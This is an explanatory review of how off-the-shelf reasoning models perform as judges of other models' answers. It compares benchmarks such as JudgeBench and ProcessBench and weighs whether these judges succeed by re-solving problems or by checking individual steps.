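# Off-the-shelf reasoning models as evaluators of verifiable and subjective work

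## What a judge model does and how it is scored

A judge, also called a grader or evaluator, is a language model that assesses what another model has written. It receives a task, one or more responses and instructions for assessing them, and it returns a verdict, which may be a preference, a score or the location of a mistake. Human assessment is slow and expensive, so judges now do much of the assessment. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists several uses for judges: supplying the signal for training other models, scoring benchmarks, deciding whether a new version of a product is good enough to release, and monitoring deployed products for policy violations.

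Reward models also do this work. They typically give a response only a number, and developers usually train them on records of which responses people preferred. The standard tests of judges began as tests of reward models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) gives a better and a worse response to each prompt and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) are harder tests. Researchers now run judges on all three.

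Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them to do this mostly by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. Many of the problems come from mathematics and code because a program can check them, and the training need not include any judging. Many newer models have a thinking mode that the user can switch on or off. Lail and Markham, for instance, switched reasoning off in all their tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude judges to isolate the effect of prompts.

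This kind of long reasoning differs from the short explanation that any model will write on request. The evidence on short explanations is mixed. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four ordinary models score responses with and without a brief explanation first. When they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, the judges did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. By contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges told to skip their explanation mostly became less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, weaker models got much worse, while a few strong ones held steady or improved. Neither result shows how well a model trained to reason at length will judge.

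"Off-the-shelf" means that the user supplies a prompt and does no further training for judging. This excludes the RM-R1 family of judges, even those that started out as reasoning models. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained them to imitate judgments written by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the verdict matched the label and −1 when it did not. Better prompts and repeated sampling are still allowed, and they can matter a good deal. When Lail and Markham added one sentence to a general prompt, telling the judge to check that the mathematical reasoning was valid and the answer accurate, its accuracy on mathematics rose by 12 percentage points with reasoning off. A comparison between two judges is therefore hard to interpret unless both had the same prompt.

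### Three forms of the task

In pairwise judgment, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as a function that takes an instruction *i* and a pair of responses (*r*ₘ, *r*ₙ) and returns either *m* or *n*. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two one-sentence accounts of Schrödinger's cat differ in a single word. One describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, the other as an illustration of quantum entanglement. The judge should choose the first, because superposition is correct.

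A judge can also score one response by itself, often from 1 to 10. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies a demanding version of this task, in which the judge marks a student's solution using a rubric and a reference answer (a correct answer given to the judge). If a ten-point proof reaches the right result but skips a case, the rubric may require a three-point deduction, which a judge that looks only at the last line will miss. Separate scores can also be used to choose between two responses, by picking the one with the higher score. On the Schrödinger example, a trained reward model gave the right response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, then gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one.

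In first-error location, the judge reads a solution written in steps and names the earliest wrong step or reports that there is none. One faulty solution printed by Malik and colleagues correctly lists a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80°. It then has the false claim that 80° is greater than 90°, followed by the conclusion that the triangle is obtuse. The judge should name the step with the false claim, because the conclusion follows from it. ProcessBench is the usual benchmark for this form of judging.

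The ranking of judges can change depending on whether they choose between two responses or score each one alone. In Wang and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, GPT-4o reached 90.5% when choosing and 88.0% when scoring, while smaller models often did better when scoring. Malik and colleagues tested every general-purpose model both ways and reported the higher result for each.

### Accuracy, chance and order

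Accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict matches the label. When a judge scores responses separately, the calculation over *N* pairs is

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1[ *s*(better response) > *s*(worse response) ]

where *s* is the score and the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Guessing gives 50% on pairs. RewardBench 2 mostly offers four responses, one of them right, so guessing gives 25% there. An accuracy of 80% covers 60% of the distance from chance to perfection in a test with pairs, and 73% of it in a test with four responses. For first-error location chance depends on the length of the solution: ten steps plus "no error" make eleven options, and a random pick succeeds about 9% of the time.

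Ties complicate scoring because papers count them differently. Wang and colleagues give half a point for a tied pair. Malik and colleagues split the point among the responses that share the top score. Lail and Markham count any tie for the top score as wrong. A judge that gives every response 7 out of 10 would thus score 50%, 25% or 0% under these respective rules. Real judges tie often. In Lail and Markham's baseline, GPT-5.4 produced ties on 20.4% of items and reached 71.7% accuracy. Averaging eight scores per response reduced ties to 4.5% and raised accuracy to 81.5%. This gain of about ten points required no change of model and no extra reasoning, which makes it a useful comparison when a thinking mode brings a similar gain.

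Small gains on small categories may be due to chance. On a category of 183 items, with accuracy near 80%, the 95% margin of error is about six points in either direction.

Judges that compare responses tend to favour a position, such as the first, so the order of presentation matters. A judge that always picks the first response scores 100% if the test always lists the right response first, and 50% if the order is random. Researchers therefore present each pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. Wang and colleagues average the two outputs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a check in which every judge also saw all 1,850 preference pairs in reversed order. Of these pairs, 1,500 came from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

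Some benchmarks show each pair in both orders and count it as correct only if the combined verdict favours the right response. Under this rule, the judge that always picks the first response contradicts itself on every pair and scores 0%. A judge that guesses at random and never declares a tie is right in both orders only a quarter of the time. A score of 60% under this rule is therefore much better than 60% from a single showing, and the two figures are not directly comparable.

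### Verifiable and subjective tasks

A task is verifiable if a fixed procedure, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and check its output), can mark the result right or wrong. A task is subjective if its labels record people's preferences, which may differ even among competent people. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, then divides verifiable tasks into those whose answers can be graded by simple rules and those whose answers take reasoning to grade even with an answer key, because two formulas can look quite different and still be equal.

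*CompassVerifier* (2025) draws this distinction differently. It reserves "objective judgment" for cases where the judge has the correct answer, and classes the search for wrong steps as "subjective judgment", along with assessments of creativity and harmlessness. Its categories depend on whether the judge has the answer, which is separate from whether the task is verifiable. A mathematics problem remains verifiable when the judge has no answer key, because someone with the key could still mark it.

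Some verifiable work can be judged without long reasoning. *JEV-as-a-Judge* distinguishes verdicts that a judge can read directly from the text from verdicts that it must derive, such as whether a mathematical solution is correct. One item in RewardBench 2 requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, which a program can check and a reader can see at a glance.

Factual questions are hard to judge for a different reason. In RewardBench 2, a user asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, and one of the wrong responses mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. The question has a right answer, but the rules of cricket are conventions, so a judge that never learned them cannot work them out by reasoning longer. The scores that Malik and colleagues report are loosely consistent with this. Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best mathematics score among their leading models,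 89.8%, but scored only 75.5% on factuality, where a judge trained for evaluation reached 87.2%. This is only weak evidence, because the models differ in many other respects and two language models supplied the factuality labels.

Safety judgments depend partly on values, but the label on a safety item often follows a written rule. For example, RewardBench 2 labels refusal as the better response when a user requests a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. Reasonable people might disagree with that label, but a judge model given the rule can apply it almost mechanically. Without the rule, it has to infer where someone else drew the line. Malik and colleagues apparently recognised this difficulty, since they removed several categories of request on which people still disagree about how a model should behave.

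In RM-R1, Chen and colleagues instruct their judge to solve the problem first when the task involves mathematics, code or several steps of inference. For style, safety, and open-ended or factual conversation, the judge writes a rubric instead, even though factual conversation has right answers.

### The three general benchmarks

The table shows what each category contains. "Partly" marks categories where a fact, a written rule or how the pair was made determines the better response, but no mechanical procedure confirms it.

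| Benchmark | Category | Items | Content | Source of labels | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 358 | Open-ended requests, good answer against clearly weaker one | Strength of the answering model or earlier ratings, checked by hand | No |
| RewardBench | Chat-Hard | 456 | Trick instructions; answers with close ratings | Hand-checked pairs; earlier ratings | Partly |
| RewardBench | Safety | 740 | Refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones that sound harmful | Type of request, checked by hand | Partly |
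| RewardBench | Reasoning | 1,431 | 447 mathematics items; 984 code items in six languages | Reference solutions; known bugs | Yes |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 475 | Accurate answers against subtle errors | Agreement of two language models, with spot checks | Partly |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise instruction following | 160 | Requests with one exact constraint | Checking programs | Yes |
| RewardBench 2 | Math | 183 | Users' questions, school to college level | Majority vote of models, then a check by hand | Yes |
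| RewardBench 2 | Safety | 450 | Complying or refusing | Written rubrics and human checks | Partly |
| RewardBench 2 | Focus | 495 | On-topic answers against answers to an altered question | How the responses were made | Partly |
| RewardBench 2 | Ties | 102 | Questions with several right answers | Written and checked by hand | Yes |
| RM-Bench | Chat | 129 | Factual answers against copies with planted errors | Human annotators | Partly |
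| RM-Bench | Safety | 441 | Refusing or answering, as in RewardBench | Type of request, checked by annotators | Partly |
| RM-Bench | Math | 529 | Right and wrong solutions by one model | Answer keys | Yes |
| RM-Bench | Code | 228 | Right and wrong programs by one model | Unit tests | Yes |

The category names can mislead, and none of the fourteen categories is a good test of literary judgment or of fine differences in helpfulness. "Chat" in RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect errors, not whether it has taste. Liu and colleagues kept only prompts related to factual knowledge, had GPT-4o answer them, and planted errors in copies of the answers. (The paper gives the number of items as 129 in a table and 183 in the text.) Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models did worst when all the wrong responses came from models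 that were simply answering the prompt. "Chat" in RewardBench is closer to a test of preference, but many of its pairs compare a strong model's response with a much weaker model's, and a reward model had already scored 99.4% on it in 2024. Malik and colleagues avoided labels that rest on preference.

For mathematics, RewardBench pairs a reference solution with a wrong solution from a model, so a judge might tell them apart by style alone. In RM-Bench, the same model wrote both solutions. RM-Bench also includes each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Each correct version is compared with each wrong version, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the wrong response is more detailed or has more formatting. One leading reward model scored 46.6% on these, which is below chance.

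Off-the-shelf reasoning models judge much more accurately than ordinary models on most tests of mathematics and code, but they are only slightly better, and sometimes no better, at judging helpfulness, writing and safety.

One explanation for reasoning judges' larger measured gains on verifiable work is that they solve the problem themselves and compare the candidate with their own answer, which helps only when there is an answer to work out. Another is that they have learned to check steps, which is useful for a proof or a program but much less so for a friendly reply. The tests may also hide real gains on subjective work through label noise (labels that don't match the judgments they are meant to record) and saturation (scores already near the maximum). Or deliberation may be unsuited to matters of taste, so that more thinking would not help even with perfect labels.

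## The view that judges succeed by solving the problem themselves

Suppose a judge has to choose between two solutions to a competition problem, one ending in 42 and the other in 45. It can solve the problem itself, get 45, and pick the solution that agrees, without studying either one closely. If judges mostly work by re-solving problems in this way, a model that solves more problems will also judge more solutions correctly, and training on problem-solving would improve judging.

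Reasoning models solve far more math and coding problems than ordinary models do, so they more often have a correct answer to compare the candidates with. They lose this advantage on tasks that have no single correct answer, such as writing a condolence letter.

A simple formula makes the claim precise. Let *s* be the share of problems that the judge solves, and *g* the share of the remaining problems on which it still picks the right response, by luck or by some other skill. Its accuracy as a judge is then

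*J* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*

If *g* is 25%, a model that solves 20 percentage points more of the problems than another should judge 15 points more of the pairs correctly. The formula also implies that a model's judging accuracy should never be lower than its solving accuracy. But it assumes that the judge can always tell which candidate agrees with its own answer, which is easy when the answer is a number and much harder when it is a program.

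### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started from the closely related idea that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They therefore looked for questions that a model answers inconsistently.

Tan and colleagues take their knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, which has college-level exam questions in 14 subjects with up to ten options each. Their logic puzzles and competition mathematics come from LiveBench, and their programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, answers each question several times, and they mark every attempt with an answer key or unit tests. They drop questions on which the attempts are all right or all wrong, and pair one right attempt with one wrong attempt for each of the others. Of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions they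 tried, 347 had both right and wrong attempts, and they kept 11 per subject. The full set has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

One model wrote both responses, so style gives a judge little help. Length doesn't help either, since correct responses average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561. Formatting errors could still have shown which response was labelled wrong. In one case GPT-4o chose the correct jaw muscle but typed the option's letter as "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII", and the automatic marker marked it wrong. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers too, and discarded any on which the two markers disagreed.

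JudgeBench shows every pair in both orders. A judge scores a point if it picks the right response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Two ties count as wrong. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for guessing. That is correct for a judge that always follows some irrelevant feature of the text, such as its tone, but random guessing without ties earns only 25% under this rule. Their description of GPT-4o as barely better than guessing therefore slightly understates its performance.

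In its main comparison of models, JudgeBench tells the judge to write its own answer before looking at the candidates' answers, and then to compare. It therefore measures how well models judge when told to solve the problem themselves, and cannot show that they would do so unprompted.

### Results by category

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each judge got right under this prompt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are ordinary models, and the last three are reasoning models. "High" is o3-mini's highest reasoning setting. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025.

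| Judge | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | Overall (350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

o3-mini (high) is more accurate than GPT-4o by 40 percentage points on coding, 36 on reasoning, 17 on knowledge and 12.5 on mathematics. The small gain on mathematics is weak evidence against the re-solving view, because GPT-4o was already much more accurate there. The error rate falls least on knowledge, by about a third, compared with half on mathematics, 78% on reasoning and 100% on coding.

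The coding figure comes from only 42 pairs, so each pair is worth 2.4 points. GPT-4o got 25 right, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.595 × 0.405 / 42), or about 15 points, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 74%. That formula wrongly gives a margin of zero for a perfect score. A better lower bound is the true accuracy that would produce 42 successes in a row 2.5% of the time. Solving *p*⁴² = 0.025 gives *p* ≈ 0.92. The two ranges are far apart, so sampling error does not explain the improvement, but it could easily explain o3-mini's three-pair lead over DeepSeek-R1. The mathematics gain of seven pairs is also uncertain. If the two scores came from separate samples, the margin on their difference would be about 14 points.

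GPT-4o is also an unfair baseline, because the pairs come from questions that it sometimes got wrong. To test this, Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o did not do better on Claude's pairs, scoring 53.9% compared with 56.6% on its own. But three other judges also scored between one and seven points lower on Claude's pairs, so those pairs seem to be harder in general. It is therefore unclear how much GPT-4o is disadvantaged by judging pairs built from its own answers.

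Claude is a fairer baseline for the original pairs, and comparing against it fits the re-solving view better. o3-mini (high) leads Claude by 36 points on coding, 23 on reasoning and 21 on mathematics, but by only 5 on knowledge, which is within sampling error. DeepSeek-R1 leads Claude by 29 points on coding and trails it by 3 on knowledge. Long reasoning seems to help most when the judge can derive the answer, and to help little when the judge would need a fact it lacks. The knowledge category includes both kinds of question, since a physics question may need a calculation while a law question needs a rule.

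These models come from different companies and differ in much besides their reasoning. Comparing o3-mini with itself at different reasoning-effort settings removes that problem. Moving from the low setting to the high one raises accuracy from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning and from 83.3% to 100% on coding, but only from 83.9% to 87.5% on mathematics and from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge. Later work on JudgeBench has used a stricter test, switching thinking off altogether in a single model.

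All four JudgeBench categories are verifiable, so the benchmark can show that reasoning models gain more on some kinds of verifiable work than on others, but it cannot by itself show a gap between verifiable and subjective tasks.

### When the same model solves and judges

Tan and colleagues also directly tested the link between solving and judging. They gave four ordinary models the questions behind the pairs and compared each model's solving accuracy with its judging accuracy. Each cell below gives the solving score, then the judging score.

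| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.7 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

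(The paper prints Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics the other way round. The arithmetic shows that they are swapped, since 67.86% is 38 out of 56 and matches no whole number out of 98. The table has them in the right places.)

Overall, the two scores nearly match for three of the four models, and Tan and colleagues conclude that a judge's ability to verify solutions is highly correlated with its ability to solve the problem. The match is less impressive than it looks because guessing gets a judge at least a quarter of the pairs but gets a solver almost nothing. The overall scores also hide two large differences that partly cancel out. Every model judges better than it solves on mathematics, although Llama does so by a single pair, and every model solves better than it judges on coding, by 14 to 38 points.

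The coding result contradicts the formula, under which *J* can never fall below *s*. Claude solved 37 of the 42 coding problems but judged only 27 of the pairs correctly, so on at least ten problems it could write a working program but failed to identify the working one in the pair. The likely reason is that comparing programs is hard even for a judge that has written its own. Two correct programs can have almost no lines in common, and a wrong program can differ from a right one in a single boundary condition, so the judge must still trace what the candidates do. Telling GPT-4o to write an answer first did not help it on code. It judged 25 coding pairs correctly with that prompt and 26 with a shorter one that asked only for a verdict. On mathematics, it judged 37 pairs correctly with the shorter prompt and 42 with the longer one. The shorter prompt also forbade any explanation, so even the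 mathematics gain may not come from re-solving.

The coding results, which look like the strongest evidence for this view, also create a difficulty for it. Reasoning models bring the largest gain on code, where an ordinary model's own solution helps it least. Claude solved six more coding problems than GPT-4o but judged only two more pairs correctly. At that rate, even a perfect solver would fall well short of o3-mini's 42 out of 42. Reasoning models must also be better at comparing or tracing programs, which is a different skill from writing them. CodeJudgeBench, a benchmark for judging code, allows a closer look at this.

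Mathematics raises the opposite problem. Gemini solved 21 of the 56 problems and judged 36 of the pairs correctly, so at least 15 of its correct verdicts were on problems it had failed to solve. Some of these may be lucky guesses. In others, seeing two candidate solutions probably helped, because the judge could test each answer or spot a mistake in the algebra. Tan and colleagues favour the last explanation, suggesting that logical errors are generally easier to spot in mathematics.

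The weaker claim that a better solver tends to be a better judge is still plausible, even though judging involves more than solving. The four models rank in the same order for solving and judging on code, but not on mathematics, where, with 56 pairs, the judging scores are too close together to rank the models with confidence. All four are ordinary models, so the comparison does not show how closely solving and judging ability match in reasoning models.

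### Better solvers as judges in other tests

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested the weaker claim on more models. They mainly studied self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Eleven ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions came from MATH500 (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice factual questions) and MBPP+ (short programs). To measure accuracy, the researchers kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer and showed each pair in both orders.

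Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers on all three sets. The correlation between solving and judging accuracy was 0.80 on mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 on code. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 92.4% of the mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 54.1% for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The high correlation for code is compatible with JudgeBench, because models can be worse at judging code than at writing it and still rank in the same order on both.

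However, the design would produce a correlation between solving and judging even if the judges had no skill at judging, because every pair contains the judge's own answer. Suppose a judge always votes for itself, and its opponent solves half of the problems. If the judge solves 80% of them and the two make their mistakes independently, only the judge is right on 40% of problems and only the opponent is right on 10%. Among pairs with exactly one correct answer, the judge's accuracy is then 80%. If it solves only 40% of the problems, its accuracy falls to 40%.

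Some of the judges came close to working this way. When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer to a mathematics problem was wrong and the other answer was right, it still backed its own 86% of the time, although it made few such mistakes. But the judges gave their verdicts as a single token, with no written working, so they had no room to solve the problem again. The correlations therefore support a link between solving and judging ability, but they provide little evidence that judges succeed by re-solving the problem.

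Chen and colleagues then let the judges reason. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B favored its own wrong answers 71% of the time without reasoning and 56% of the time when it first wrote a short explanation. A model built on the same base and trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning did so 35% of the time. The relative reductions were larger on mathematics and code than on factual questions. Re-solving would explain this pattern well, because a fresh attempt gives the judge another chance to find its mistake only if it can work out the answer.

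A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, not because it favours its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated difficulty from self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges were misled about as often as before. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave a slightly larger share of its vote to other models' wrong answers than to its own. Larger Qwen models, however, still clearly preferred their own answers.

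This result fits the idea that judges fail on the questions they fail to solve, but a hard question could cause both failures even if the judge never tries to solve it while judging. The details also count against the strict version of the view. On mathematics problems they had answered wrongly, ten of the eleven judges still gave the wrong response less than half of the vote on average, so they could often favour a right answer they had not found themselves. Roytburg and colleagues also found that asking ordinary models to reason step by step reduced self-preference only in some cases and increased it in several Qwen models. They did not repeat the test with models trained to reason at length.

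Better evidence for re-solving comes from the mistakes that strong judges make. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 21 models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, mark one answer at a time as correct or incorrect across nine sets of problems. Better solvers tended to be more accurate judges. But they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. A judge that re-solves should show this pattern, because it will tend to repeat the mistake it made as a solver and then find that the two answers agree. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's errors.

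Lu and colleagues explain part of this differently. In their view, strong models already check their work while solving, so another check is unlikely to catch the errors that remain. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases are a rough measure of checking, but their frequency makes the explanation plausible.

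In the same tests, which included no coding, judges did best relative to solvers on mathematics and on logic problems such as Sudoku. A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, which takes far less work than solving the puzzle. For factual questions, Lu and colleagues conclude that verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. The close match between solving and judging that the re-solving view implies therefore appears most clearly on factual questions, where long reasoning helps least.

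### What the view predicts

If reasoning judges do better because they solve the problem themselves, most of their advantage should disappear when every judge receives a correct answer, since an ordinary model would then only have to compare the response with that answer. Tests with reference answers are therefore the most direct check on this view, provided the answers are short enough to compare easily.

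If judges succeed by solving the problem themselves, a reasoning judge should do much better on problems it can solve than on equally hard problems it cannot. It should be especially likely to fail when the wrong candidate gives the same answer as its own attempt. Comparing solved with unsolved problems of equal difficulty would remove the main weakness of the correlations above. Within a knowledge test, gains should be larger on questions that need a calculation than on those that need only recall.

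If this view is right, longer reasoning should help judges less with finding the first error in a solution than with choosing between final answers. A judge that works out that the answer is 45 can infer that a solution ending in 42 contains a mistake, but not which line it is on. On subjective work, longer reasoning should help little or not at all, except where a response contains something the judge can work out, such as a sum in a business letter or a date in a travel plan.

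## The view that reasoning models have learned to check steps

A model that works on a hard problem for several thousand words will usually make mistakes, and it will reach the right answer only if it catches them. Reinforcement learning rewards the right answer, so it should also strengthen habits that catch mistakes, such as testing a formula on a number, rereading a line or going back to an earlier step. On this view, those habits form a separate skill of checking. A model with this skill can examine someone else's solution line by line, and may find an error even if it could not solve the problem itself.

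If reasoning models have learned to check steps, that would explain why their gains as judges differ between domains. A judge can check whether each line of a proof or program follows from the lines before it. A restaurant recommendation or a short poem has few such steps, so skill at checking them helps a judge little.

Checking should be most visible in first-error location, where knowing the right answer is not enough.

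### How ProcessBench works

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families. Of these, 400 are for grade-school problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each are for problems from MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both mostly Olympiad problems). Half of the solutions for each set reach the right final answer.

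Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. They counted incorrect calculations, invalid inferences, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications as errors. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if the three disagreed. The researchers discarded a solution if no three experts agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions, probably including some of the hardest.

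Only the first error counts, because the steps after it are hard to label. Suppose a solution finds *x* = 2 when the right value is 3, and then doubles it to get 4. The doubling is valid but the result is wrong, so experts could reasonably disagree about how to mark that line.

To score a judge, Zheng and colleagues take its accuracy on faulty solutions, *a*, where it must name the exact step, and its accuracy on correct solutions, *b*, where it must report no error. They combine the two in a harmonic mean, which they call F1:

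F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o located 45.2% of the errors and approved 65.6% of the correct solutions. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of these two rates, 2 × 45.2 × 65.6 / (45.2 + 65.6), or 53.5. The harmonic mean is low when either rate is low, so a judge that approves everything has an F1 of zero, even though its ordinary average is 50. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct came close to this on MATH, where it approved 98.3% of the correct solutions but located 3.4% of the errors, for an F1 of 6.5.

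### Scores by difficulty

The table compares two ordinary models with two reasoning models: o1-mini, a smaller relative of OpenAI's o1, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early one from Alibaba's Qwen team. When a judge was run eight times, the score is for its majority verdict.

| Judge | Runs | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
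| o1-mini | 1 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8 | 65.6 | 53.1 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 49.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 8 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1 | 59.8 | 49.4 | 35.9 | 35.7 | 45.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 1 | 70.9 | 56.3 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 49.1 |

o1-mini leads GPT-4o by 14 points on grade-school problems and by 29 to 36 on the Olympiad groups. It is better at recognising sound work as well as at finding errors. On OlympiadBench it approved 95.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 58.4% for GPT-4o, and located 80.2% of the errors, compared with 45.8%.

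The re-solving account predicts smaller gains here than in choosing between two answers, yet o3-mini led GPT-4o by only 12.5 points on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs. The comparison is loose because the models, problems and scores all differ, and GPT-4o already did well on those pairs.

The result for QwQ-32B-Preview depends on the number of runs. It leads the ordinary model of the same size by 22 points with eight votes but by only four with one run, and on the two hardest groups the single run falls about a point behind. Voting helps most when a judge's correct verdicts agree and its wrong ones fall on different steps, so this model could apparently find many of the errors, but not reliably in a single run. The comparison between o1-mini and GPT-4o doesn't have this problem because each model ran once.

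A later reasoning model of the same size outperformed the instruct model without voting. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports an average of 74.5 from one pass for QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview model, compared with 45.0 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The lead again grows with difficulty, from 16 points on GSM8K to 37 on Omni-MATH.

### An error found without the answer

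One problem in the benchmark is to find the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The first step of the solution gives the period of cosine as 360°, and the second subtracts 360 from 568 to get 208. The third uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°), which leads to *n* = 28. The right answer is 152, since cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°).

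Zheng and colleagues print QwQ-32B-Preview's full response. The model accepts the first two steps after checking the subtraction. At the third, it goes through several cosine identities, then tries θ = 30° and finds that cos 150° is −√3/2 while cos 30° is √3/2. It identifies the third step as the error and stops without working out that *n* is 152.

The researchers chose this single example, so it shows that a judge can work this way but not how often it does. A judge could also find the same error through a subtler form of re-solving, in which it writes its own solution, reaches cos 208° = −cos 28°, and looks for the first line where the candidate's solution differs. This works well only when the two solutions take the same route.

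### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are a better test of the two accounts, because a judge that compares only final answers will approve them. They are common on hard problems. Among solutions with the right answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

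Zheng and colleagues do not report separate scores for faulty solutions that reach the right answer, but a minimum for o1-mini can be calculated from their totals. Omni-MATH has 759 faulty solutions, of which 500 end in a wrong answer and 259 in the right one. A judge that reports an error only when the answer is wrong can locate at most 500 of the 759 errors, or 65.9%. o1-mini located 74.8%, or 568, so at least 68 were in solutions with the right answer. If it did equally well on both kinds, the figure would be about 194. The same calculation for OlympiadBench gives a minimum of 30 out of 161.

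o1-mini wrongly objected to only 8% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, so a habit of objecting to everything doesn't explain this result. At least one reasoning model therefore does something that comparing answers cannot do. It is less certain that it does this better than an ordinary model, because GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview both scored below 65.9% on faulty solutions, and the calculation gives no minimum for either.

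An ordinary model can fail in the way we would expect if it were comparing final answers instead of checking steps. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a correct reference solution and asked it to criticise another solution step by step. The model often approved every intermediate step, then called the last one wrong because the answer didn't match the reference. ProcessBench counts that verdict as correct only if the error is in the last step.

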